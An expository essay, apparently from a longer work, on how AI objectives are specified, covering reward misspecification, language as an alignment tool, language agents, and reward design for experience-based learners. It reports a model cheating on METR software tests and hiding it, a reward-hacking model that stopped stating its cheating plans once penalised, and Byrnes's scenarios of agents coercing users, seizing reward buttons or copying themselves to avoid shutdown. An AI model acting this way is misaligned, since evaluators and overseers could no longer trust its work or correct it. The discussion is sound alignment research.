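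In their simplest simulated maps, where the sensors could identify each type of terrain, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava. It also helped with a form of reward hacking. On the practice map, two sensors always gave matching readings, but on the new map, one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well on the practice map. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors read as the target.

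In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each cell and no category for lava. The method still worked well when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. Planning for the worst case also requires a point of comparison, much as a side-effect penalty needs a baseline. The researchers tried several, and typical behaviour on the practice map worked best, probably because the new maps were so similar to it.

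Alice has less to foresee than the designer who had to list every kind of vase, but she still has to supply a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the program knows the reward she wrote, all the rewards she could have written, and how the robot behaves under each. The program also needs a starting range of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one. In the experiments, every reward was a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. If the robot measured terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would match what Alice wants.

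The method also assumes that Alice would have noticed bad behaviour on the practice map. The experiments didn't test this assumption on people, since the researchers generated the flawed rewards themselves. Dragan, who helped to develop the method, still thinks a learner should stay uncertain about its reward, but she points out that uncertainty doesn't correct feedback that is consistently wrong. If Alice's practice map did include lava and she failed to see that it was damaging the robot's wheels, the robot would infer that she doesn't mind lava and confidently drive through it.

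## The factory worker and the factory controller: what language adds

An owner who tells a worker to "make more clips" leaves out far more than Alice did when she forgot about lava. The owner doesn't mention the guard on the press, the solvent filter or the colleague at the next machine, but a sensible worker looks after them anyway. If the owner gives the controller the same order, as a reward for each clip, it spends 9.99 hours of a ten-hour shift on production and almost none on upkeep.

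### What the worker adds to the order

Suppose the worker has been spending four hours of each shift on production and six on upkeep. When he hears the order, he will probably stop polishing brass, keep changing the filters, and end up spending about five hours on each, which happens to be best for the owner. He can do this without knowing the formula for what she values, because he knows what filters are for and assumes she didn't mean for him to ruin the river.

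The worker can also ask questions. If he asks, "Should I skip Friday's filter change?", the owner may think about the filter for the first time in months. Such a question can reveal a missing limit before it causes harm, whereas at the cooling plants one could have gone unnoticed.

Correcting the worker also takes little effort. If the owner sees him running the press with the guard up and tells him that somebody could lose a finger, he will also be more careful at the wire cutter, which she didn't mention. A new penalty for an open guard on the press teaches the controller about that guard, but any effect on what it does at the wire cutter depends on how its network happens to generalise.

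Economists call an agreement like the worker's an incomplete contract. It has gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, writing them all down would cost more than it saved, and courts couldn't check some of the terms. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI in 2019. They point out that contracts between people work despite the gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. The worker's contract needn't forbid him to injure his colleagues, since everyone involved already understands that he mustn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can use law and culture to fill in an incomplete contract, as people do.

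Part of that structure is enforcement. A worker who removes the guard may lose his job or end up in court. A controller has no job to lose, and a fine for the factory doesn't affect the controller's behaviour unless someone subtracts it from the controller's reward. So the worker can work out the implied terms and has reasons to keep them, while the controller lacks both. Language might help the controller work out the terms, but it is less clear that it would give the controller reasons to keep them.

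### The argument from unequal information

LaCroix claims that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment. He doesn't claim that it is sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to align their values. His first argument has three premises:

1. The value alignment problem is a principal–agent problem, of the kind that Holmström and Milgrom studied.
2. Principal–agent problems come from unequal information, and not from differing aims as such.
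3. Language is uniquely good at transferring information, because it can do so to any degree of detail.

It follows, he argues, that solving an alignment problem means transferring information, and that complex problems need the kind of transfer only language provides.

For the second premise he relies on a result that the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort set out in 2002. If the agent has no private information, the principal can offer a contract that makes him do exactly what she would have done herself, even if he would prefer something else. In the clip factory, an owner who can see every minute of upkeep could pay for the shift only if the worker does five hours of it, so even a lazy worker would do five hours. Such a contract may not work if the worker knows something the owner doesn't, such as how skilled he is (hidden knowledge) or whether he really cleaned the filter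 (hidden action), or if both of them know the facts but no third party can verify them.

LaCroix then argues that a problem can arise even when two parties have the same aim. In his example, one player chooses a number, the other guesses it, and both win if the guess is right. If the number is between one and ten, a guesser with no other information is wrong nine times out of ten.

He also draws on evidence about people. Parents often succeed in raising children whose values may differ from their own and whom they can only partly control, so aligning the values of intelligent agents is possible. Language probably evolved partly because our ancestors had to cooperate in demanding ways. The less common ground two agents share, the richer the language they need, which is a bad sign for machines, since they would presumably share very little with us.

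### Who is missing the information?

The objections to these premises are offered here as arguments to weigh, not as reports of published replies to LaCroix.

The first premise is correct in that the owner does delegate. But principal–agent theory starts with an agent who already has his own aims, so the principal has to use the contract to win him over. A controller has no aims before training, and the reward helps create any aims it ends up with. Results about contracts therefore don't automatically apply to rewards, just as the advice to pay a weak bonus didn't.

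A bigger problem with the second premise is that the two cases differ in who lacks information. When the worker hides his skill or idleness, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. In the controller's case, the owner knows that the filter keeps solvent out of the river, and the controller doesn't. Laffont and Martimort's result is about an agent's private information, so it gives no reason to think that telling the controller more about the owner's values would help. In the guessing game, the guesser lacks information, as the controller does, but the players already want the same thing, whereas a controller rewarded for clips may not want what the owner wants.

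Suppose someone told the controller everything the owner cares about. It could then predict how she would react to each schedule, but if its reward counted only clips, 9.99 hours of production would still score higher than five. If the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had known that its designers wanted a race, circling the lagoon would still have earned it more points than racing.

Information from the agent is also less useful when aims differ. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a situation where an informed party can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The further apart the two parties' interests are, the less the informed one can credibly convey, and beyond a certain point it can convey nothing. A worker who hates changing filters can tell the owner he changed one when he hasn't, so the owner is better off looking at the filter than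 asking him.

Unequal information may not be necessary for failure either. Before OpenAI trained the boat, neither the designers nor the learner knew about the loop in the lagoon, yet the reward was already wrong. The information does seem to have become unequal during training, when the learner found the loop, and a learner that could describe it would probably have been a great help. But the original mistake came from a situation that nobody had foreseen, which is the main concern of the theory of incomplete contracts.

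LaCroix's definition of the alignment problem is broader than his argument. By his definition, a problem can arise whenever the agent's objective differs from the principal's *or* their information is unequal, but his argument treats unequal information as both necessary and sufficient. "Sufficient" is too strong, since a worker can be ignorant of the owner's birthday without harming the factory. A more defensible claim is that delegation often goes wrong because the agent lacks relevant information, but can also go wrong because the agent has the information and gives it no weight.

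### Guide dogs and formulas

Trained animals seem to be a counterexample to the claim that only language can specify an objective. Trainers teach a guide dog with rewards, corrections and a small set of commands. Although nobody has explained traffic to it, a good guide dog will refuse the command to go forward if a car is coming, disobeying the literal order to serve the order's purpose.

The guide dog is a weaker example than it looks, because LaCroix accepts that simple communication can align simple values, and a guide dog's job is narrow. Trainers deliberately rehearse the refusals with the dog, so it isn't working out the exceptions for itself. It also starts with much that a controller lacks, including a body that cars can hurt and an interest in people that thousands of years of breeding have strengthened. The dog does show that a learner's starting point can make up for a lot of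 missing instruction.

Formal languages are a better test. Temporal logic, one of the alternatives to reward that Abel and Ho list, can express rules about what happens over time. With G for "at all times" and F for "at some later time", the owner could write:

G(press running → guard closed)

G(filter clogged → F(filter changed))

The first formula means that the guard is closed whenever the press runs. The second means that every time the filter clogs, someone changes it later. Formulas can be nested to any depth, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. LaCroix uses these two features, recursion and compositionality, to explain what is special about language. But software can turn many such formulas into limits on a controller, which will then keep the guard closed while the press runs without understanding the formula. A designer who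 writes an ordinary reward function also uses a compositional language, since every programming language is one.

LaCroix could reply that he means natural language. Then something other than compositional structure has to explain its advantage, and "any degree of detail" doesn't explain it in the worker's case. The owner's order was three words long, and it worked because the worker could supply the rest. The 83 limits at the cooling plants were far more detailed, yet the engineers could not tell whether they were complete.

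A formula can refer to a clogged filter only if someone has defined "clogged" in terms of a sensor reading, and it can express "don't hurt anyone" only if someone has defined hurting. The worker already has those definitions, or at least a good enough sense of what they cover.

### Words without goodwill, and goodwill without words

This suggests the controller might be missing something that usually comes with language, rather than language itself. It helps to imagine giving the order to people who have only some of the worker's advantages.

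| Who gets the order | Shares a language with the owner | Knows what guards and filters are for | Wants the factory to do well | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | More clips, guard on |
| Experienced worker from abroad | No | Yes | Yes | A slow start, guard on |
| Worker in a work-to-rule protest | Yes | Yes | Not at the moment | Exactly what the order says |
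| Controller rewarded per clip | No | No | No | Almost no upkeep |

In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what their written rules require and nothing more. This works because the rules are so incomplete. The protesters understand perfectly well what the owner wants, but they have stopped filling in the gaps for her. The worker from abroad, by contrast, needs someone to show him with gestures which machine to run, but he will leave its guard on without being told.

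There is some evidence that goodwill can come before much language. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 18-month-old children, who can barely talk, will hand an adult an object that he has dropped and is reaching for. They rarely do so if he threw it down on purpose. So they seem to work out what he wants and help him get it without being told to. Young chimpanzees also helped with some of the simpler tasks.

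The best reply is that language helps people acquire concepts. LaCroix cites research that connects children's language with their ability to reason about others' beliefs, and notes that each generation uses language to pass on subtle norms. The worker from abroad learned what guards and filters are for in *some* language. A one-year-old, who has little language, can hand over a dropped clothes peg but couldn't work out a safe limit for solvent in a river.

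That is a good argument that people need language to acquire complicated values, but it doesn't show that the owner has to address the controller in language. Drivers had learned partly from words that nobody parks on a ramp, and the traffic controller had indirect access to that norm through its penalty for straying from human driving. LaCroix also makes a weaker claim, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values, and none of these objections applies to it.

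### Brittle rules and brittle objectives

LaCroix's second argument starts from the history of AI. Early researchers wrote expert knowledge into their programs as explicit rules. That worked for simple tasks, but the number of situations grows too fast for anyone to write a rule for each. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a factory allow more than a million combinations. Machine learning did better because it let programs learn most of the rules from data. But people still write the objective by hand. LaCroix thinks this makes the "values" in these systems as brittle as the old rules, and that they will need a similar change from rigid to flexible.

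The description fits many of the failures discussed so far. For example, Glukhov's kitchen robot needs new constraints if the family gets a parakeet, and a hand-written rule book fails in the same way.

The analogy becomes awkward at the remedy, because learning replaced the hand-written rules. LaCroix explains that neural networks succeeded partly because much intuitive knowledge is hard to put into words. If values are also hard to put into words, this history is a reason to learn the objective from examples, and perhaps even a reason not to rely on verbal instructions.

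He rejects learning from behaviour because many different rewards fit the same behaviour, as with the man on the coast road, and because behaviour is only a proxy for what people value. He also objects that the method assumes people act optimally. That is no longer true of every such method, since the rule used to train the backflipping robot allows for mistakes, though only random ones.

His most persuasive point here is that asking people what they want is much quicker than working it out by watching them, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to watch. The backflip took about 900 comparisons to convey, though English has a word for it. Values also change, so what a system learned in advance can go out of date, but a person can announce a change of mind in one sentence.

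But sentences are ambiguous too. "Make more clips" could come from an owner who wants a slightly busier shift or from one who wants more clips whatever the consequences. People also misreport what they want, or don't know it until they see the result. The facility managers at the cooling plants spoke the same language as the engineers, but the engineers still needed many conversations to learn the managers' limits.

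### Goals written in English

If a controller does badly because it lacks language, one could build a controller that has it. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents "bypass" the problem of reward misspecification. Such an agent combines a large language model with a program that keeps files of ordinary sentences, which serve as the agent's goals, beliefs and plans. The program repeatedly prompts the model to summarise what has happened and decide what to do next, based on the files.

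Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short written backstory, and the program records its experiences as sentences. One agent, Sam Moore, took up the goal of running in a local election, though no one had written a reward for campaigning. He spent the day talking to the other villagers until everyone was discussing his chances.

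Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revisit the standard failures with this design in mind. They would tell the arm with the Lego bricks to put the red ones on top of the blue ones, and it wouldn't flip a brick over, because a good language model distinguishes stacking from flipping. They would tell the boat to try to win the race. They apply the same argument to goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment they describe, a reinforcement learner trained where keys were scarce and chests were plentiful kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A language agent told what keys are for should stop once it has enough.

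They think this makes a large difference to the risk of disaster. They start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance that people will catastrophically lose control if artificial general intelligence arrives. Halving two of Carlsmith's probabilities and cutting another by a quarter reduces this to 1.9%. Dividing two of them by ten and halving another reduces it to 0.05%. They offer both calculations as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on how convincing one finds the argument.

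The argument is quite convincing for a case like the boat, where the designers could easily have said what they wanted and went wrong only in turning it into a number. It helps less with machinery. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experiment, and suggest giving them reinforcement learning modules for narrow jobs. Adjusting the speed and pressure of a clip press many times a second is probably such a job. Someone, or the language model itself, would still have to write the module's reward.

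### What readers of the argument objected to

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the argument online, where readers raised several difficulties and the two philosophers answered some of them.

One reader pointed out that English sentences in an agent's memory needn't mean what they appear to mean. For example, a programmer could build an agent that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. The reply was that anyone who knows how the agent is built can translate the sentences. That answers the contrived example, but it doesn't show that the language model will treat an ordinary sentence the way its author intended. Another reader worried that it might not, because models that imitate people may also pick up people's unstated goals.

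The more serious objection is that companies will want better agents and will get them by training the underlying language model with reinforcement learning. This brings back a reward, and with it strategies that nobody expects. The philosophers replied that they didn't have such a system in mind and had only argued that *some* ways of building language agents are safer. A critic answered that it then matters which kind people will build. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, because the lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend on the safer kind being widely used.

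A third dispute was about whether the language model could secretly use the agent for its own ends. The philosophers argued that to do this, the model would have to recognise from scattered prompts that it was inside an agent, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but people couldn't. Readers replied that a long prompt full of the model's own earlier attempts would reveal that it was inside an agent, and that it needn't store a plan if it could work out the same one each time. The original argument also assumed that nobody tells the model its answers are controlling anything, which is a poor description of models that developers now train and test as agents.

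Inchul Yum (2024) accepts that language agents are easier to align but thinks this is a danger, because an agent that fills in the gaps in a factory owner's orders would do the same for a criminal. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of the harms Yum lists don't depend on alignment, since better surveillance systems, for instance, will probably come anyway. He adds that Yum leaves out the catastrophes that alignment might prevent. Both assume that these agents will do what people mean.

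LaCroix doubts that language models communicate at all. He argues that they learn which words are likely to follow which, and that no system can learn meaning from the form of words alone. In his view, the output looks meaningful because readers project meaning onto it. He therefore sees no cause for optimism in recent language models, even those trained to give answers people approve of, because being useful is different from being aligned.

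He also concedes that functional understanding might be all that some forms of misalignment require, which makes the question much less pressing. The factory owner doesn't need a theory of meaning. If she says "be careful around the presses" and the agent reliably keeps every guard closed, it has understood her well enough.

The concession also makes the main claim hard to test. If language models turn out to be badly aligned, one can say that they never had real language. If a later model has real language and is better aligned, LaCroix counts that as further evidence for his claim. A complex system that was robustly aligned without language would refute it, but there is no agreed point at which a system becomes complex or its alignment robust. He also suggests that if mastering language is as hard as building human-level AI, then aligning complex systems is impossible. That doesn't follow.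 It would be very hard, but many people are trying to build human-level AI because they think it can be done.

### A model that understood the test

Language agents could also fail as the work-to-rule protester does, by understanding the request and doing something else. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its software tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and then tried to conceal this.

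METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The more than 100 tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gives over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

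The two figures differ by a factor of about 24, but the model may not have cheated on most of the tasks. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the longest task in the set, so it comes from extending a curve, and a modest number of extra successes on long tasks can change it a great deal. The gap does show how misleading a test can be when a model can pass it without doing the work.

OpenAI seems to have seen the same thing. R&D World quotes OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

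Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. The model writes long programs from written instructions, and if it did try to hide what it had done, it could presumably tell that the testers would object. The comparison with other models calls for caution. METR could count only the cheating it detected, and OpenAI had given METR the model's unedited reasoning, which may have made cheating easier to detect than in some earlier models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. And a high rate of cheating doesn't show what caused it. Training that rewards passing tests is an obvious possibility, but a model could also have learned tricks from human text or interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour.

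Evidence from a training run is more useful on that point. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that automatic tests graded. The model learned to get credit by making a program exit before all the tests had run, and its written reasoning sometimes included the plan. This is the same kind of reward hacking as the boat's, but in a system that could read the task description.

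The explanation is probably the same as for the boat. The instruction is part of what the model observes, but training adjusts the model according to the reward. If an owner tells a language agent to make more clips safely and then trains it on the number of clips, each update makes it more likely to do whatever raised the count. Its knowledge of what she meant remains available, and can even help it find gaps between the reward and her intent.

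Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the model whenever its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had counted on people being able to read an agent's plans in plain English and stop the bad ones. That protection is weaker when training has rewarded a model for plans that look harmless.

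## The learner without human text: turning requests into rewards

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what tests are for, though they may still cheat on a test. Some well-funded researchers now want to build general learners that start without this background, so specifying objectives for such learners has become a practical problem again.

David Silver, who had a central role in building AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026) describes this in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* as the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI, a UK government fund, has also invested. Stanciuc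 (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google Cloud will supply the computing power.

Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* says they want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they're right, a reward that people write once will probably go out of date too.

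The boldest descriptions of Ineffable's plan come from its investors. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin promise a "superlearner" with "no pre-training", and in *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures expects it to rediscover even language. Both are pitches for a system that nobody has shown yet. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver also speaks of a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he calls building such a company "a huge responsibility".

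None of these statements explains what the learner's reward would be, and neither company appears to have published a reward function or a safety plan. The most specific account is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter that Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote before Silver started his company, and it may not describe what either company is building.

### Which number for "learn Spanish"?

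Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover advice that is better than the expert realises. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than judging the recipe as an expert might.

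A single fixed signal wouldn't let users steer the agent towards different goals. So Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward. In a simple version, the network gives each signal a weight that depends on the user's request:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are measurements and the w's are the weights. Learning happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the current weights. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction.

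Suppose Tom wants to talk to his wife's family in Madrid, and he asks the agent to help him learn Spanish. The agent can teach him in three ways:

| Teaching plan | Exam score | Hours of conversation a week | Tom's satisfaction during lessons (out of 10) | Can he talk to the family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old exam papers | 90 | 0 | 4 | Barely |
| Difficult conversation, with corrections | 80 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
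| Easy chat, with constant praise | 60 | 6 | 9 | Barely |

The network starts with the exam score alone, as Silver and Sutton suggest for this request, and the agent chooses old exam papers. Tom is bored and gives the lessons 4 out of 10, so the upper level adds w points for each hour of conversation. Difficult conversation now scores 80 + 3w, which is higher than both other plans when w is between about 3.3 and 6.7.

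The correction has worked so far, but Tom enjoys easy chat even more, so the upper level still has an incentive to raise w. At w = 10, easy chat scores 120 and difficult conversation 110. Tom's satisfaction rises to 9, but he can barely talk to the family again.

Each level uses a proxy. The exam score and the hours of conversation stand in for Tom's Spanish, and his satisfaction stands in for what he wants from the lessons. Feedback can correct the score and hours only as far as his satisfaction accurately reflects what he wants.

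Asking Tom later would help. If he rated the lessons after a week in Madrid, he would rate difficult conversation highest, and this is the kind of feedback Silver and Sutton prefer. But he may go to Madrid only once a year, and one rating gives little information about which of a year's lessons were at fault.

Something also has to interpret Tom's request. If the network was trained on human text, it already associates Spanish with exams and conversation, but then the learner without human text depends on a network that was trained on a lot of it. If the network has no such training, "help me learn Spanish" is just a pattern of input, and training has to find the right signals from Tom's ratings alone. With a hundred signals to choose from, that could take a great many ratings. Even a learner that had invented its own language would still need to learn Tom's. Silver and Sutton's chapter is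 compatible with either version, since their agents learn "predominantly" from experience.

### An adjustable reward as a safety feature

Silver and Sutton think an agent is safer if its reward can be changed. In their version of the paperclip story, the reward changes when people show concern, before the factories use up the Earth. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, but concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

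Another safeguard they mention is that real experiments take time. A new drug still needs trials, however clever its designer, and this might slow down an AI that was improving itself. The safeguard is weaker where an AI can practice quickly and without physical experiments. For example, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

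AlphaProof also had an unusually good reward, because a formal proof checker can verify each step. No comparable checker exists for Tom's Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that the rewards for many real-world goals seem ill-defined.

Their answer to the paperclip story resembles the factory owner's strategy of correcting the reward as she goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such corrections bring steady improvement if, among other things, the machine doesn't stop the owner from intervening. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, thinks a capable enough agent would stop her.

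### Why Byrnes expects indifference

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning. But he argues that their proposal would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die. It would cooperate for as long as doing so benefited it.

He first takes the rewards literally. If the reward for "improve my fitness" depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, a powerful agent could score well by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could earn or steal money around the world in case it needed it, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

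User feedback doesn't remove the problem, because a powerful agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes doesn't think the upper level helps either, because it can only choose among the rewards the network can express, a set he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If they would all lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

Engineers normally fix a bad reward by trial and error, switching the agent off between attempts. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to make a lot of money. It stops working once an agent can foresee that it might be switched off and can plan to avoid it, for example by behaving well until it has copied itself somewhere else.

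An agent that has earned its rewards by pleasing people may not end up caring about those people. Byrnes thinks we expect it to because we are used to humans. If you see Ahmed queue and then get an ice cream, you learn how to get one, but that gives you a reason to queue only if you already like ice cream. Similarly, an agent can learn exactly what makes Tom miserable without acquiring any reason to avoid it. Most people do have such a reason, because innate social drives make other people's welfare and approval rewarding in themselves.

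Today's language models pick up human habits, including kindness, from the text they imitate, so Byrnes takes a language model's apparent niceness as some evidence that it really is nice. A learner with no human text has neither humans' innate drives nor this imitation, so he thinks any kindness it showed would almost certainly be an act.

This doesn't require the agent to want the reward itself, and Turner doubts that training produces agents that do. Byrnes thinks agents tend to want whatever has usually come just before the reward, such as somebody pressing a button. He also points out that a learner's goals can differ from its reward, as when a person avoids an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Similarly, an artificial agent could avoid having its goals changed.

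### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on the post suggested that reward hacking might hold back dangerous AI as well as useful AI. An agent that writes papers that only look correct isn't worth much, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very powerful.

Byrnes replied that a simple reward button could be enough to make an agent profitable. An owner could tell the agent to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had arrived and she had made her checks. That would work until the agent could seize the button. The reader objected that keeping people involved in the grading would remove most of the value of automation. They also disagreed about whether AI could safely do alignment research. The reader thought checking a solution is much easier than finding one, while Byrnes expected people to reward arguments that were convincing but wrong.

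Another reader thought that ordinary human feedback would deal with the forced exercise, because an agent that is still forming its values is too weak to force anyone to do anything without getting bad feedback. This reader worried more about an agent whose goal fits all the feedback so far but turns out to be strange in new situations. Byrnes answered that a good learner can revise its early lessons, just as a chess program that first learns to protect its queen can later learn when to sacrifice it.

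A third reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem and that there will be time to work on it before AI can do irreversible damage. Byrnes replied that nobody knows the problem has a solution until somebody finds one, though he guesses that it does. Silver's position seems more cautious than the chapter's tone suggests. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and thinks an enormous amount of research is still needed.

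Byrnes's examples are a convincing test of the proposal, because every reward the proposal describes depends on signals that a capable enough agent could tamper with. His near-certainty about the result is harder to accept, because the snake-pit argument assumes an agent that can do almost anything and will push its reward to the limit. A tutor that can only choose the next exercise can't bribe an examiner, though it can still teach Tom badly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will keep noticing and correcting faults as agents gain more ways to act, and neither offers an experiment that would settle the question.

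### Rewards that depend on what the learner thinks

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can greatly change what a program learns to do. If a program like AlphaZero got +1 for losing at the board game Reversi and −1 for winning, it would become superhuman at losing.

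Almost all the rewards engineers use are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", meaning they depend on what the agent does and what happens around it. A penalty for lying is therefore a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose Tom's tutor gains 10 points by faking an exam result and loses 50 if someone finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, faking is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points on average. Better checks that raise the chance to 30% make faking worth −5, but the tutor can then earn more reward by finding a way to bring the chance back down.

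Byrnes hopes that human social drives can suggest an alternative. People can feel bad just from believing that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and will never find out what they did. The reward depends on a thought, so hiding the evidence doesn't remove the bad feeling. Curiosity rewards, which some engineers already use, also depend on what happens inside the learner.

His account of how this might work starts with a detector in the brain that responds to the faces and voices of people who are physically present. A second system learns to predict when the detector will respond, and it also responds to thoughts about absent people. This second system learns only when somebody is there. If it kept learning the rest of the time, it would learn that thoughts of absent friends never set off the detector, and people would stop caring about anyone they couldn't see.

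A learner whose desires fit its reward too closely will exploit every mistake in the reward, but pausing the learning early in this way makes the learner's desires depend on whatever it happened to experience first. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

He has also suggested having an agent judge each plan partly by whether people remain in control throughout. A reward for the final result alone would allow an agent to take control now and give it back later. This is harder for a learner without text because its internal model of the world has no labels. Someone would have to find the part that represents people, or people being in control, before a reward could depend on it.

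Even then, the learner might come to think in ways that the reward doesn't detect, as one reader worried. This is worth taking seriously because a language model stopped mentioning its plans to cheat after OpenAI penalised them. Byrnes notes that people do something similar when they shut out others' suffering because it is too painful, but he thinks it's too early to call the problem unsolvable. It is also unclear who the learner would sympathise with. An agent trained mostly among other AIs might feel for them and be indifferent to humans.

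### Language models that write the reward

A narrower way of turning requests into rewards already works for robots. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues built Eureka, in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions as code. GPT-4 gets a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 candidate rewards. A separate learner trains on each candidate without ever receiving the description. Eureka then scores the trained learners on a fixed measure of success, gives GPT-4 the best reward and a record of how training went, and prompts it for improved versions. It repeats this for five rounds.

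Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. With these rewards and training in stages, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen.

Eureka has the same two levels as Silver and Sutton's proposal, with a fixed measure of success in place of the user's satisfaction. People wrote that measure, which for a running humanoid robot was forward speed. Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person described what was wrong with the robot's gait and GPT-4 revised the reward. The robot then ran more slowly, so it scored lower on the original measure, but 15 of the 20 people who compared the two gaits preferred the new one.

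In 2024, some of the same researchers extended the method to real robots and called it DrEureka. They found that they had to prompt GPT-4 explicitly for safe behaviour. Without that instruction, it wrote a reward that made a four-legged robot run fast in simulation by dragging its hip along the ground, and the real robot fell face-first at the starting line. GPT-4's training text presumably included enough about walking to show that this was a bad gait, but that information doesn't reach the learner unless GPT-4 writes it into the reward code.

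Two papers published in 2025 changed how the rewards are chosen and weighted. In REvolve, Rishi Hazra and colleagues had people judge the learners' behaviour, because qualities such as good driving are hard to capture in a formula. In ELEMENTAL, Letian Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose which features of a task matter, then set the weights from human demonstrations because such models are poor at balancing features. They reported a 42.3% improvement in task success over earlier methods.

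Franklin Cardenoso and Wouter Caarls had a language model derive the measure of success from the task description, instead of having a human write it. Their best rewards did about as well as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so the method needs several runs to find a good one. A language model also writes both the reward and the test of the reward, so if it misunderstands the task in the same way both times, the test won't reveal the mistake.

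### Whether the aim gets through

A language model would probably write a better reward for Tom's tutor than the exam score. It could reward conversation and listening, and penalise contact with the examiner or lessons at three in the morning, without Tom having to think of any of these. This is an advance on the problem of the vases, because people have written a great deal about what can go wrong in a house or a classroom, and a language model can turn some of that writing into a list that no single designer would have produced.

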